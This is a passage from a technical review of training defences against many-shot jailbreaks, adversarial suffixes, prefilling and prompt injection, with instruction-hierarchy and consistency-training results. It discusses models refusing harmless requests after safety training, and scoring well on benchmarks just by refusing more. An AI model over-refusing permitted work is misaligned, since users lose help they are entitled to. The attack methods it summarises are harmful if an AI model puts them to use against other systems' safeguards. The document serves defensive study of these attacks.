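The relation was also less consistent for search methods that the models had not trained against. For one of these, GCQ, the correlation was at least 0.70 in Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B but zero in Llama-3-8B. Two others almost never succeeded after training, which left little variation to measure. Training on longer suffixes also did not steadily improve protection against PAIR, an attack in which another language model rewrites the whole request. PAIR's success rate against Vicuna-7B fell from 84% to 53% after training on 5-token suffixes, and was 55% after training on 50-token suffixes.

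### Perturbing embeddings instead of tokens

Continuous adversarial training avoids searching for tokens, which takes a lot of compute. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. The training algorithm directly shifts each embedding by at most a distance ε, in the direction that makes a harmful answer most likely, and trains the model to refuse. The shifted embeddings usually match no real token, so it isn't obvious why this training should help against attacks made of text.

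Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer an explanation using the same regression problem. They add an embedding matrix to the linear network, shift the embeddings of all N examples during training, and then attack the last M inputs themselves, shifting each by up to a distance ρ. They prove that the error is at most

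O((1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴)) + O(1)

The σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which describe how strongly it stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. For a given embedding matrix, training with a larger ε lowers the first term, so training against shifted embeddings also limits the damage from shifted inputs.

Training length does not appear in this formula because the training attack covers every example. Attack length appears only in the factor 1 + Mρ²/N², where M can't exceed N. With 100 examples and ρ = 3, that factor rises only from 1 to 1.09 as the attack grows from no examples to all 100. The earlier bound grows with the square of the attack length, even though the two attacks are nearly the same, so neither formula should be taken as a law for real models.

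The bound suggests that embedding matrices with very large or very small singular values make a model less robust. Fu and Wang therefore added a penalty on the variance of the singular values and compared the resulting method, ER-CAT, with ordinary continuous training on six models. Both methods greatly lowered attack success. On Vicuna-7B, ordinary continuous training reduced the success rate of one suffix attack from 84.6% to 12.6%, and ER-CAT reduced it to 16.4%.

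The loss of ordinary usefulness varied by model. Fu and Wang measured usefulness by how often a judge preferred the model's answers to those of an older model. For Vicuna-7B, this rate fell from 77% to 37% with ordinary continuous training but only to 65% with ER-CAT. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate was lower with ER-CAT (30%) than with ordinary continuous training (46%). The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because ER-CAT also gave the adversarial part of the objective a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.5, which alone could explain some of the better answers. Varying the strength of the penalty had no consistent effect.

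### From suffixes to demonstrations

The longest suffix in these experiments, 120 tokens, is about as long as one exchange in a many-shot attack. The search program picks the suffix's tokens for their effect on one model, and they often mean nothing to a reader, whereas an invented exchange is ordinary text that works as evidence.

The regression problem resembles a many-shot attack more closely, since its corrupted pairs are examples. But the linear network averages over its examples, so an attack's effect depends on the share of corrupted pairs. In a many-shot attack, every example is bad, and the danger comes from how many there are. Such an attack also breaks the assumption that M doesn't outgrow N, because it contains no clean examples.

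The square-root rule would be very useful if it applied to shots. If training on 49-shot attacks were just enough to resist 48 shots, then resisting 768 shots, sixteen times as many, would require training on only about 200. But the one comparable result with demonstrations is discouraging, because training Claude models on up to 10 shots did not flatten the curve even as far as 30 shots.

Fu and colleagues varied training length and attack length separately and tested every combination. This method carries over to many-shot attacks, but nobody appears to have used it there.

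### What recent measurements show

Anil and colleagues plotted harmful answers against the number of shots for Claude 2.0, but there seems to be no such plot for models released in 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports 94.67% harmless responses to single harmful requests without a system prompt, and gives separate results for conversations in which a simulated user gradually pushes towards harm. It does not break down its results on harmful requests by number of shots or prompt length. Reviewers found that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set, and Anthropic lists maintaining a safety judgement through a long conversation as an area for improvement.

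The closest recent data on attack length come from Chen and colleagues, who attacked older models with 32 to 256 shots. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more often as the attacks got longer, reaching 10.7% and 12.1% at 256 shots. Llama-3.1-8B's rate peaked at 63.5% with 64 shots, so more shots did not always help the attacker. Qwen2.5-7B's rate rose from 22.0% to 39.5%, although the paper's main comparison already lists 39.5% at 32 shots.

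Chen and colleagues also tested two defences that train a model on harmful multi-turn conversations. At 32 shots, these lowered the attack success rate against Llama from 63.5% to 28.0% and 25.0%, but Chen and colleagues tested longer attacks only on the untrained models and their own defence. That defence adds one example of a refusal after the final request and changes no weights. It kept the success rate at about 4% or less at every length for all four models. Putting the same example at the start of a 32-shot prompt lowered the rate for Llama only to 58.0%.

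Other studies lengthen the context without adding demonstrations. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) follows a user who keeps pressing for harmful help. Nearly all replies were safe at the start, but only about 45% were safe by the eleventh turn. By then the model had made real concessions, which could act as evidence in the context much as invented ones do. The user's continuing pressure may also explain part of the fall.

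A longer context can make a model's responses less safe even when the added text contains no misbehaviour. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on openly harmful requests placed inside long texts. The average share of safe responses was 100% without the added text, 96% at 16,000 tokens and 95% at 64,000. Most models hardly changed, but Gemini 3 Flash dropped to 55%.

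Hadeliya and colleagues padded tasks for AI agents with up to 200,000 random tokens. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but only by half according to the main text. Grok 4 Fast's performance on harmless tasks also fell to zero, so its lower refusal rate did not mean it was carrying out more harmful tasks.

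Random tokens changed how often these models refused, even though such tokens are not evidence that the assistant is compliant. A rise in harmful answers over thousands of shots could therefore come partly from length alone, and a fall could mean that the model no longer functions. A test of a trained defence at such lengths would need a control prompt of equal length filled with neutral text. Subtracting the control's log-odds would then leave the effect of the examples.

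## Does instruction-hierarchy training make a model give less weight to untrusted text?

Unlike training on many-shot attacks, which covers one kind of text, instruction-hierarchy training teaches a model to rank text by its source. A system message outranks a user message, which outranks a web search result, and the model learns that it should follow the higher-ranked text when two conflict. If a model gave low-ranked text no weight as evidence, invented exchanges from a user could not influence it, however many there were.

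Instruction-hierarchy training makes models much better at choosing between conflicting commands, but hardly anyone has tested whether it also makes them learn less from untrusted examples. The closest measurements suggest that a good part of its effect is to change the model's baseline tendency to refuse.

### Answering as if the text were not there

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI introduced instruction-hierarchy training in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They compared the models of the time to a computer on which every program runs with full administrator rights, because a sentence on a web page could direct a model as effectively as the developer's instructions. Attackers exploited this with prompt injection, hiding commands in text the model was only supposed to process, such as an email it had to summarise.

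Wallace and colleagues trained the model differently on lower-ranked instructions that fit the higher-ranked ones and on those that conflict with them. If a developer has set up a model to sell cars, for example, it should follow a user's request to speak Spanish but not an order to sell a car for a dollar. For compatible instructions, they took a request such as a 20-line poem in Spanish, split it into parts and spread the parts over messages of different rank. They then trained the model on the answer it would have given to the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they used "context ignorance", which means training the model on the answer it would have given if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. Where no useful answer was possible, they trained it to refuse.

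Context ignorance is close to a definition of zero weight, because text that doesn't change an answer's probability adds nothing to its log-odds. But the model was not supposed to ignore the text altogether. If the system message asks for a translation and the user's text contains an order to print some phrase, the model should translate the order instead of following it. An invented exchange contains no command, so a model could learn perfectly to separate content from commands and still treat the exchange as evidence of how the assistant in this conversation behaves.

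Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on this data and compared it with a copy trained without the hierarchy examples. Robustness improved by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on types of attack they left out of training, including jailbreaks. Training also worked much better than a system message that explained the hierarchy.

The gain on jailbreaks, however, is hard to attribute to the hierarchy. In those tests the jailbreak was in the system message, which has the highest rank, so discounting only low-ranked text would not have made the model safer. The trained model may instead have become quicker to refuse, since it did worse than the comparison model on harmless requests that look like jailbreaks.

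### How IH-Challenge works

OpenAI's later training set is more careful about this shortcut. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the hierarchy as a rule about sets of permitted answers. B₀ is the set of all possible answers. The rule then goes through the roles from the highest to the lowest (system, developer, user, tool). If Cᵢ is the set of answers that role i's instructions allow, then

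Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one answer is in both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise

Suppose the system message requires valid JSON (a structured data format) and the developer wants the word "kiwi" in every answer. An answer can satisfy both instructions, so both apply. The user asks for plain prose with no JSON. No answer can satisfy all three instructions, so the model disregards the user's and returns JSON with "kiwi" in it.

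This rule is all-or-nothing. Repeating the user's instruction a thousand times doesn't change Cᵢ, so the ideal slope for repeated commands is exactly zero. The rule doesn't cover a thousand examples of plain-prose answers, because they contain no commands and so define no set Cᵢ.

Each training task starts as a skeleton with a higher-ranked instruction, an empty slot for a lower-ranked message, and a short Python program that grades the answer. A language model wrote the skeletons, along with sample answers that should pass or fail. Guo and colleagues kept a skeleton only if its grader sorted the samples correctly, and then reviewed the tasks by hand. The tasks are deliberately easy, so a failure should come from the conflict between instructions rather than from the task's difficulty. Some tell the model never to output a certain PIN, others combine two to six such constraints, and others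 ask for the last city named in a message, in a strict format. The grade depends only on the higher-ranked instruction, so it remains valid whatever text fills the slot.

During training, a second model, the attacker, fills the slot. It writes a message, tries it on the current version of the model in training, receives the grade and revises the message, until it stops or reaches its limit on tries. The attacker's weights never change, but its messages get harder because it has to beat a model that is improving. The model in training then writes several answers to the finished prompt, the Python program grades them, and a policy-gradient update reinforces the high-scoring ones. Guo and colleagues mixed in some ordinary tasks to preserve the model's other abilities.

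A model could do well on most of these tasks by refusing whenever it saw the word "password". But in one group of tasks, the request only looks forbidden (the system message may say that the password is not confidential), and a refusal counts as a failure.

### Results for GPT-5-Mini

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on this data. The table shows the share of tests in which the model followed the higher-ranked instruction, and then measures of general quality.

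| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 robustness tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| System message against user | 84% | 95% |
| System message against developer | 86% | 86% |
| Commands injected into tool results (OpenAI's internal test) | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public injection test | 88% | 91% |
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 83% | 83% |
| Chat answers preferred to those of OpenAI's o1 | 71% | 66% |
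| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

When the system message contained a safety policy, the training also reduced unsafe behaviour from 6.6% to 0.7%, although no training task involved harmful requests of this kind. Guo and colleagues suggest that the model now treats an unsafe request as a low-ranked instruction that conflicts with a high-ranked one. That explanation applies only when the policy is written in the context. In a many-shot attack on a model without a system message, there is no higher-ranked text for the model to follow, so only the disposition in its weights can keep it from complying.

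To test the model against adaptive attackers, Guo and colleagues paid 127 remote workers to attack it, with bounties for success. The workers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks with the original model and 11.7% with the trained one, although they made more attempts per task on the trained model (52 against 33). A second check of each answer by the same model lowered the trained model's figure to 7.1%. The success rate per attempt fell from 1.5% to 0.4%, a drop of about 1.3 in log-odds. Either a lower starting point or less weight on the attacker's text would produce such a drop.

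A further experiment shows that the trained model still gave low-ranked text some weight. Guo and colleagues froze the model and used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against it, starting from a version of GPT-5 without safety guardrails. The attacker's success rate started low and climbed gradually. If low-ranked text had no influence on the answer, no message would have worked better than any other, and the attacker could not have improved. Some influence is unavoidable because the model still has to follow users' instructions when they don't conflict with higher-ranked ones.

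### Better judgement or quicker refusal?

When Guo and colleagues left out the tasks that penalise needless refusals, average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, and the safety score also rose. But compliance with permitted requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness on safety-related conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

A model can improve its score on conflicts just by refusing more. In the Bayesian formula, this would lower the prior b for complying and leave the evidence weight γ unchanged. A benchmark that contains only conflicts can't distinguish this from better judgement about who may give orders, so we also need to check whether the model still complies with permitted requests. After training on the full set, GPT-5-Mini complied with 90% of permitted requests on TensorTrust, a test built from a password-guarding game, compared with 91% before. It must have learned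 something about the messages themselves, and not only to refuse more often.

Knowing which instructions to follow is different from learning less from each example in the context. The tests by Wallace and colleagues and by Guo and colleagues set one instruction against another. Neither paper reports how a model's resistance changes as the number of examples grows.

### Does it matter how the text is labelled?

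A model can give less weight to untrusted text only if it can tell which text is untrusted. Anil and colleagues varied the labels on the invented turns in attacks on Claude 2.0 by swapping the user and assistant labels, translating them into another language, and replacing them with "Question" and "Answer". These unusual labels moved the intercept of the attack curve but hardly changed its slope.

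Swapping the labels should have changed the slope if the weight of each exchange depended on them. The result therefore suggests that Claude 2.0 learned from the exchanges at much the same rate regardless of who seemed to be speaking. This is weak evidence because, with NLLs of around 120 to 140 nats, the slope mostly reflects wording. Claude 2.0 also predates Wallace and colleagues' proposal, so the experiment doesn't show how labels would affect the slope after hierarchy training.

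Another weakness of labels is that they are ordinary tokens in the same stream as everything else. *Instructional Segment Embedding* argues that even with delimiters and training, the architecture still treats all inputs equally, and proposes marking the source inside the network instead. The method learns a vector for each level of the hierarchy and, like the method in *Role embeddings*, adds a vector to the embedding of every token. The software assigns the levels, so a user can't imitate a higher one by typing. Wallace and colleagues had suggested specialised embeddings as a next step.

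The most informative test of these embeddings concerns refusals. Bolliger and Jäger (2026), in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a hierarchy of five levels, from the platform's rules (level 0) down to data and tool results (level 4). They used a variant of DPO in which the preferred answer follows the higher-ranked instruction and the rejected answer follows the lower-ranked one. For a conflict between levels i and j, the objective aims to raise the log-odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one by at least

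3 · (j − i) · (4 − i)

with the constants they chose. That is 48 nats when a tool result tries to override the platform's rules, but only 3 when it tries to override the user. These amounts depend on the two levels and not on how much low-ranked text there is. A model could meet the target by moving its starting point and keeping its slope.

This training raised the share of conflicts resolved correctly from 24.5% to 83.8%, while the model refused 5.7% of matched harmless prompts. To test what the embeddings contributed, Bolliger and Jäger removed them from a version with a simpler formula, in which the target depends only on the distance between levels. Correct resolutions fell only from 71.9% to 67.7%, but refusals of harmless prompts rose from 2.4% to 57.6%. They conclude that the embeddings mainly calibrate the threshold for refusing. They think that without embeddings, the model detects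 that a prompt has several marked parts but can't identify each part's level, so it defaults to refusing.

The tests on conflicts with tool results partly contradict this, because the version without embeddings followed the higher-ranked instruction much less often in them. But it also followed the lower-ranked instruction less often than any other version, so most of those failures were probably refusals as well. The experiment covers one small model with one training run per version, so a four-point difference could easily be chance, though a 55-point difference is unlikely to be.

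A refusal threshold corresponds to the intercept. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) makes a similar distinction for written system prompts, some of which state the instruction hierarchy. It reports that system prompts change a model's general leaning more than its ability to tell cases apart.

Another method changes the weight of the text directly, without training. In a transformer, each attention head adds up contributions from earlier tokens. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) look for heads in which the lower-ranked instruction contributes more to the next token than the higher-ranked one, then scale the lower-ranked contribution down and the higher-ranked one up. On one set of simple conflicts, Llama-3.1-8B followed the system message 6.8% of the time without this change and 83.5%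 with it.

This kind of scaling should reduce the influence of each exchange in a long run of invented ones, though Zeng and colleagues tested it only on single instructions. It would also apply to any text someone had marked as conflicting, so if that included the moderator's two hundred labelled comments, the model would learn less from them too.

### How well do newer models keep the order?

*IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations, which correctly resolved between 32.9% and 97.8% of conflicts between instructions. On average, models followed the system message over the user in 84.6% of cases and the user's request over text from a tool in 69.6%. Each test has a single user message, so the benchmark doesn't measure how models behave in long conversations.

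Several models in this benchmark resisted injected commands to take an unauthorised action more reliably than commands to change the language of the answer or misreport a fact. Training that reduced the weight of all text from tools by the same factor might have protected them more evenly, so these models seem more likely to have learned which requests are dangerous. They may also have been more inclined to follow some of these requests than others before training.

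Models find an instruction hierarchy harder to follow when it has more levels. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts up to 12 levels of instructions into one message, each tagged with its rank. The best models completed about 40% of the tasks, which require following every instruction that takes priority at once. Changing how the tags expressed the ranks lowered the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by more than 8%. Newer models may do better. The benchmark mostly tests whether a model can read and apply stated priorities, and a model might do that well while still picking up habits from untrusted examples.

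### When examples contradict an instruction

*IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), an older benchmark from a different team, is more relevant to this question. It ranks the conversation history below the current user message and above tool results. In one experiment, the system message set formatting rules for answers, and an earlier turn in the conversation either followed or broke them. The table shows average scores for following the system message as more of the conversation contradicts it.

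| What contradicts the system message | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Sonnet | All models in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.8% | 69.5% | 79.6% |
| An earlier reply in the wrong format | 78.1% | 57.2% | 68.9% |
| The earlier reply and the user message before it | 73.2% | 35.9% | 59.5% |
| Both of these and the current user message | 28.6% | 6.3% | 17.7% |

The second row is a many-shot attack with one harmless shot. A single reply in the wrong format, with no accompanying command, lowered the models' scores by about 11 points on average, while a command in the current message lowered them far more.

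Zhang and colleagues think GPT-4o did best on the whole benchmark because OpenAI had trained it on the instruction hierarchy. It also started well ahead of Claude 3 Sonnet here, but the single contrary reply lowered its log-odds of following the system message by about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for Claude 3 Sonnet. This is what we would expect if hierarchy training raised a model's initial tendency to follow the system message without changing how much weight it gives an example. The calculation is rough, because both models break some formatting rules even when nothing conflicts, and they differ in much more than hierarchy training.

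The same benchmark varied how forcefully the lower-ranked instruction was worded. When the system message told the models to extract certain words and nothing else, their average score was 37.1% against a mild contrary request from the user and 16.3% against a strict one. Under the hierarchy, the tone of a low-ranked command should make no difference. Adding a statement of the hierarchy to the system message hardly helped: Llama-3.1-70B's overall score under conflict rose from 14.0% to 17.1%, and GPT-4o did worse on several groups of tasks. (The warnings that Anil and colleagues put around their 205-shot attack worked far better, but they addressed jailbreaking specifically.)

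*Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) does vary the number of examples. It gave models a user instruction, such as to answer in a certain language, followed by up to 50 invented assistant turns that followed a different pattern. User messages outrank assistant messages in OpenAI's scheme, so the instruction conflicts with lower-ranked text that contains only demonstrations. Across 13 models and 16 instructions, average compliance with the instruction ranged from 1% to 99% and had little relation to the models' general ability. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) summarizes the finding as models switching from the instruction to the pattern after repeated contrary examples.

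The 99% average shows that a model can follow an instruction despite dozens of contrary examples, but because it combines results from different lengths, we can't tell whether the starting point or the slope is responsible. Camassa and Shiller also compared finished models, which differ in size, training data and other ways, so we can't attribute their results to hierarchy training.

Models can also follow an instruction less closely as a conversation goes on, even when nobody contradicts it. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) describes a test in which Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct had a system message with the instruction to answer only in French, while the user kept asking, in English, for the next chapter of a story. After the first turn, the share of French in the answers fell from 90% to between 81% and 87%. Directing more of the model's attention to the system message seemed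 to help, but with 32 conversations per condition the differences were not statistically significant. A test with many examples would need to separate the examples' effect from this kind of drift. *Hierarchical Alignment* (2026) partly does this by comparing one-turn conflicts with persistent ones, but those conflicts are again between commands.

The published IH-Challenge tasks would make a direct test fairly easy. Researchers could take a task skeleton whose system message requires the word "kiwi" and fill its slot with N invented exchanges in which the assistant leaves the word out. They would measure an open model's log-odds of leaving the word out, for N from zero to several hundred, before and after training it on the dataset. Running the same exchanges once as user text and once as a tool result would show whether the source's rank in the hierarchy changes how fast the log-odds change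 with N. Neutral text of the same length would be the control.

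## Can a model be trained to keep refusing whatever comes before the request?

A refusal-persistence objective rewards a model for giving the same refusal whatever text surrounds the request. Consistency training makes the model answer a disguised request as it answers the plain one. Recovery training teaches it to return to refusing after a harmful start, and multi-turn safety training trains it on whole conversations with an attacker. All of these have lowered attack success rates considerably. But hardly anyone has tested them at different numbers of shots, and much of the existing data can be explained at least as well by the model being less likely to comply from the outset as by it giving less weight to the evidence in its context.

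### Making the wrapper count for nothing

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, work with pairs of prompts. The clean prompt is a bare request, and the wrapped prompt is the same request inside, for example, a role play. They compare two objectives. Output consistency, a method from earlier work on biased reasoning, records the model's reply y to the clean prompt and then trains the model to give that reply to the wrapped one:

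L_output = −log π_θ(y | wrapped)

where π_θ(y | wrapped) is the probability that a model with weights θ gives to y. Activation consistency, which Irpan and colleagues introduced, compares the model's internal activations h instead:

L_activation = average over l and t of ‖h_θ(wrapped)[l, t] − h_initial(clean)[l, t]‖²

Here l indexes the network's layers, and t indexes the tokens that both prompts share at the end. The target is the model as it was before training.

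If y is a fair sample of the model's replies, the output loss is lowest when the wrapped prompt produces the same distribution of replies as the clean one. The log-odds of complying are then the same with and without the wrapper, so the wrapper has a likelihood ratio of 1 and carries no evidence. For a wrapper of N invented exchanges, γN^(1−α) is then zero.

Zero activation loss guarantees slightly less. The model computes the first token of its reply from the activations at the last position of the prompt, so that token must have the same probabilities as on the clean prompt, but later tokens can still attend directly to the wrapper. Irpan and colleagues simulated zero loss by copying activations from clean prompts into prompts wrapped with a hint at a wrong answer. This raised the rate at which Gemma 2 2B resisted the hint from 49% to 86%. They attribute the remaining 14% to factual mistakes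 and to the model still attending to the hint as it generated its answer.

The wrappers used in training determine whether the objective changes the slope, which is the weight the model gives to evidence in its context. Suppose a model's log-odds of complying are −8 on the clean prompt, a short wrapper adds 10 and a long one adds 15. If training uses only the short wrapper, lowering the prior by 10 brings the wrapped prompt back to −8 without changing the slope. The long wrapper would then leave the model at −3. If training uses both wrappers, no single change of prior can bring both prompts back to −8, so training has to remove the long wrapper's extra effect.

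A model can also score well by refusing too much. Irpan and colleagues kept only pairs in which the model refused the clean prompt, so every target was a refusal. A prior low enough to keep the model refusing under the longest wrapper makes the output loss almost as low as possible, but it may also make the model refuse harmless requests.

Irpan and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on ClearHarm, a set of plainly harmful requests to which they added jailbreaks. Output consistency lowered the attack success rate from 67.8% to 2.9%, while activation consistency lowered it only to 52.2%. On harmless requests written to look like jailbreaks, the share that the model answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1% with output consistency and to 95.2% with activation consistency. They added no training data against needless refusals, but expect that such data would make these refusals less frequent.

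### Reasoning models and attackers that adapt

Two papers from May 2026, with some authors in common, used the method. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, applied both objectives to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. For these models, output consistency has to train on the whole reasoning text, while activation consistency needs only about six tokens, the markers that end the user's turn and open the assistant's. It uses these markers because a harmful request and its disguised version may have no other tokens in common.

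Each model was trained on about 100 pairs and 100 ordinary prompts, which were included to protect its general ability. Another language model wrote most of the jailbreaks in the pairs. The table gives attack success rates on requests outside the training pairs. For the adaptive tests, Shah and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each defended model, and counted an attack on a request as successful if any of 40 attempts worked.

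| Model | Fixed attacks, untrained | Fixed, activation | Fixed, output | Adaptive, untrained | Adaptive, activation | Adaptive, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% | 0.0% | 18.4% | 100% | 0% | 30% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2% | 2.4% | 51.0% | 100% | 14% | 36% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 73.5% | 11.2% | 14.3% | 88% | 33% | 57% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 94% | 1% | 1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 97% | 0% | 15% |

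Activation consistency did as well as or better than output consistency against every adaptive attacker, whereas Irpan and colleagues found that output consistency did better against fixed attacks on other models. Activation consistency also reduced general ability more. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell by 2.7 to 7.9 points with activation consistency and by 0.4 to 2.4 points with output consistency.

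The adaptive attacker had 40 attempts at each request, so it could break a large share of requests even with a low success rate per attempt. If every attempt were equally likely to succeed, a rate of 0.9% would be enough to break 30% of requests. The attacker was also not always strong. Against Qwen3-1.7B with output consistency, it broke 36% of requests, while the fixed jailbreaks had a success rate of 51%.

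Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, changed where the training text comes from. The model being trained writes its own reply y to the wrapped prompt, and a frozen copy scores every token of that reply as if it had seen only the clean prompt. The loss is

L_on-policy = average over y of [log π_θ(y | wrapped) − log π_initial(y | clean)]

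This is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only when they are identical. It still hardly penalises overshooting. If the frozen copy's log-odds of complying are −8, a model at −20 on the wrapped prompt is penalised by only about 0.0003 nats.

The new objective and ordinary output consistency worked about equally well against fixed attacks. Qwen3-8B's attack success rate fell from 38% to 0% with the new objective and to 4% with output consistency. Against adaptive attackers, the new objective kept the rate at about 1% or less on all three models tested. The paper gives conflicting rates for output consistency, with an average of 5% in the results section and an implied 13% in the abstract.

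The largest difference was in general ability. After output consistency training against jailbreaks, GPT-OSS-20B scored below 10% on tests of science, mathematics and instruction-following, while the new method preserved much more of its ability. However, when Shah and colleagues trained the same model on outputs with ordinary prompts in the mix, it lost only 2.4 points on MMLU. The collapse may therefore have more to do with the particular training run than with the objective. The two papers also report different results for how well output consistency protects Qwen3-8B from an adaptive attacker, who broke 30% of requests in one and about 4% in the other. That gap is as wide as most of the differences between methods. Han and colleagues also report that the new method took about 16 hours to train for three models, compared with about 20 minutes for output consistency.

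### Has the wrapper lost its influence?

A model might refuse a wrapped request because the wrapper no longer affects it, or because a stronger tendency to refuse outweighs the wrapper. Han and colleagues' experiments on sycophancy come closest to separating these explanations. They measured how often the model chose a wrong answer to multiple-choice questions with and without a user's remark favouring that answer, and took the difference to isolate the remark's effect. Their method reduced that effect by 76% to 85%, compared with 36% to 72% for output consistency.

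Accuracy on questions without the remark hardly changed, so the remark seems to have lost influence. But a model that became more certain of all its answers would also show a smaller effect in percentage points. Measuring the effect in log-odds would reveal this. The test also used only one remark as evidence, so it doesn't show what twenty would do.

For jailbreaks, the internal measurements look more like a change of prior. Shah and colleagues measured how activation training changed the activations at the start of the assistant's turn, then averaged the changes to get one direction per layer. In Qwen3-8B, adding this direction to the untrained model made it refuse jailbreaks, and subtracting it from the trained model made it comply. At moderate strengths, adding the direction caused almost no refusals of harmless prompts. The effect was also clear in Qwen3-1.7B but only partial in the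 other three models.

Bigelow and colleagues found that a steering vector of moderate strength adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, as a change of prior would. If activation training does the same, a long enough attack would overcome it. The training could instead produce a larger shift in response to a stronger wrapper, which would flatten the slope. Measuring the shift at several wrapper lengths would show which occurs.

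Output consistency seems to work differently inside the model. Irpan and colleagues found that in Gemma 3 4B it moved the activations for clean and wrapped prompts further apart, even as the replies became more alike. So the model still detects the wrapper, and may have learned to refuse in response to it.

The main experiments in these three papers don't vary the number of shots or turns. Shah and colleagues' separate work on prompt injection comes closest to testing invented exchanges, because some of its training prompts contained a forged assistant reply. Activation consistency would suit a many-shot experiment well, because the clean activations need computing only once and the loss covers the same few tokens however long the wrapper is. Irpan and colleagues warn that their models might learn to ignore too much, so the training set would also need harmless prompts full of examples, such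 as the moderator's labelled comments, and training would have to preserve the effect of those examples.

### Going back to refusing after a bad start

Recovery training is older, and deals with harmful text in the model's own reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, split the probability of a harmful reply h to a request x into two factors:

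π(h | x) = π(first token of h | x) × π(rest of h | x, first token of h)

A reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so safety training can make a compliant reply to a harmful request very unlikely by lowering only the probability of its first token. Qi and colleagues found that the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B differed from their base models mainly in the first few tokens of a reply. Some software lets users write the opening of the model's reply, which is called prefilling. A user who writes a compliant opening bypasses the tokens that safety training changed most.

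To extend the protection, they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful reply h and a refusal r. The model saw the first k tokens of h and had to continue with r. The objective is

w · E[−log π(r | x, first k tokens of h)] + (1 − w) · E[−log π(y′ | x′)]

where E is an average over the training data, and x′ and y′ are ordinary requests and the model's original answers to them. The weight w was 0.2. Half of the time k was zero, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100.

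Qi and colleagues then tested the model with 5 to 40 tokens of a harmful reply already in place. The last two columns show their percentages as log-odds.

| Tokens supplied | Harmful, before | Harmful, after | Log-odds before | Log-odds after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% | −0.32 | −3.55 |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% | +0.06 | −3.51 |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% | +0.25 | −3.35 |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% | +0.28 | −3.06 |

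Training lowered the log-odds by 3.2 to 3.6 at every length but barely changed how much they rose between 5 and 40 tokens. The increase was 0.60 before training and 0.49 after it, a difference well within the margin of error.

The first five tokens may be different. With no tokens supplied, the original model gave harmful replies at most about 1.5% of the time, so its log-odds of a harmful reply rose by nearly 4 over those five tokens. Training may have removed most of that rise or lowered the starting log-odds. To tell which, we would need the trained model's log-odds with no tokens supplied, which are probably too low to estimate by counting replies.

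The training only slightly reduced how often judges preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model, from 51.8% to 49.5%. The trained model remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples, although these attacks often worked less well than before. This result is relevant to many-shot attacks if Chen and colleagues are right that such an attack acts like a brief round of fine-tuning on harmful examples.

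Later work extended the effect further into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains on preference pairs in stages and measures how strongly the model suppresses each token of an unsafe reply. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, this measure averaged 9.0 across three models, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that models already have much of the information they need to stop a harmful reply they have begun. It inserts the markers that open an assistant's turn into the middle of the reply and reads the model's activations there. As replies went on, these activations distinguished harmful from harmless ones more clearly, even when the model would have carried on writing the harmful reply.

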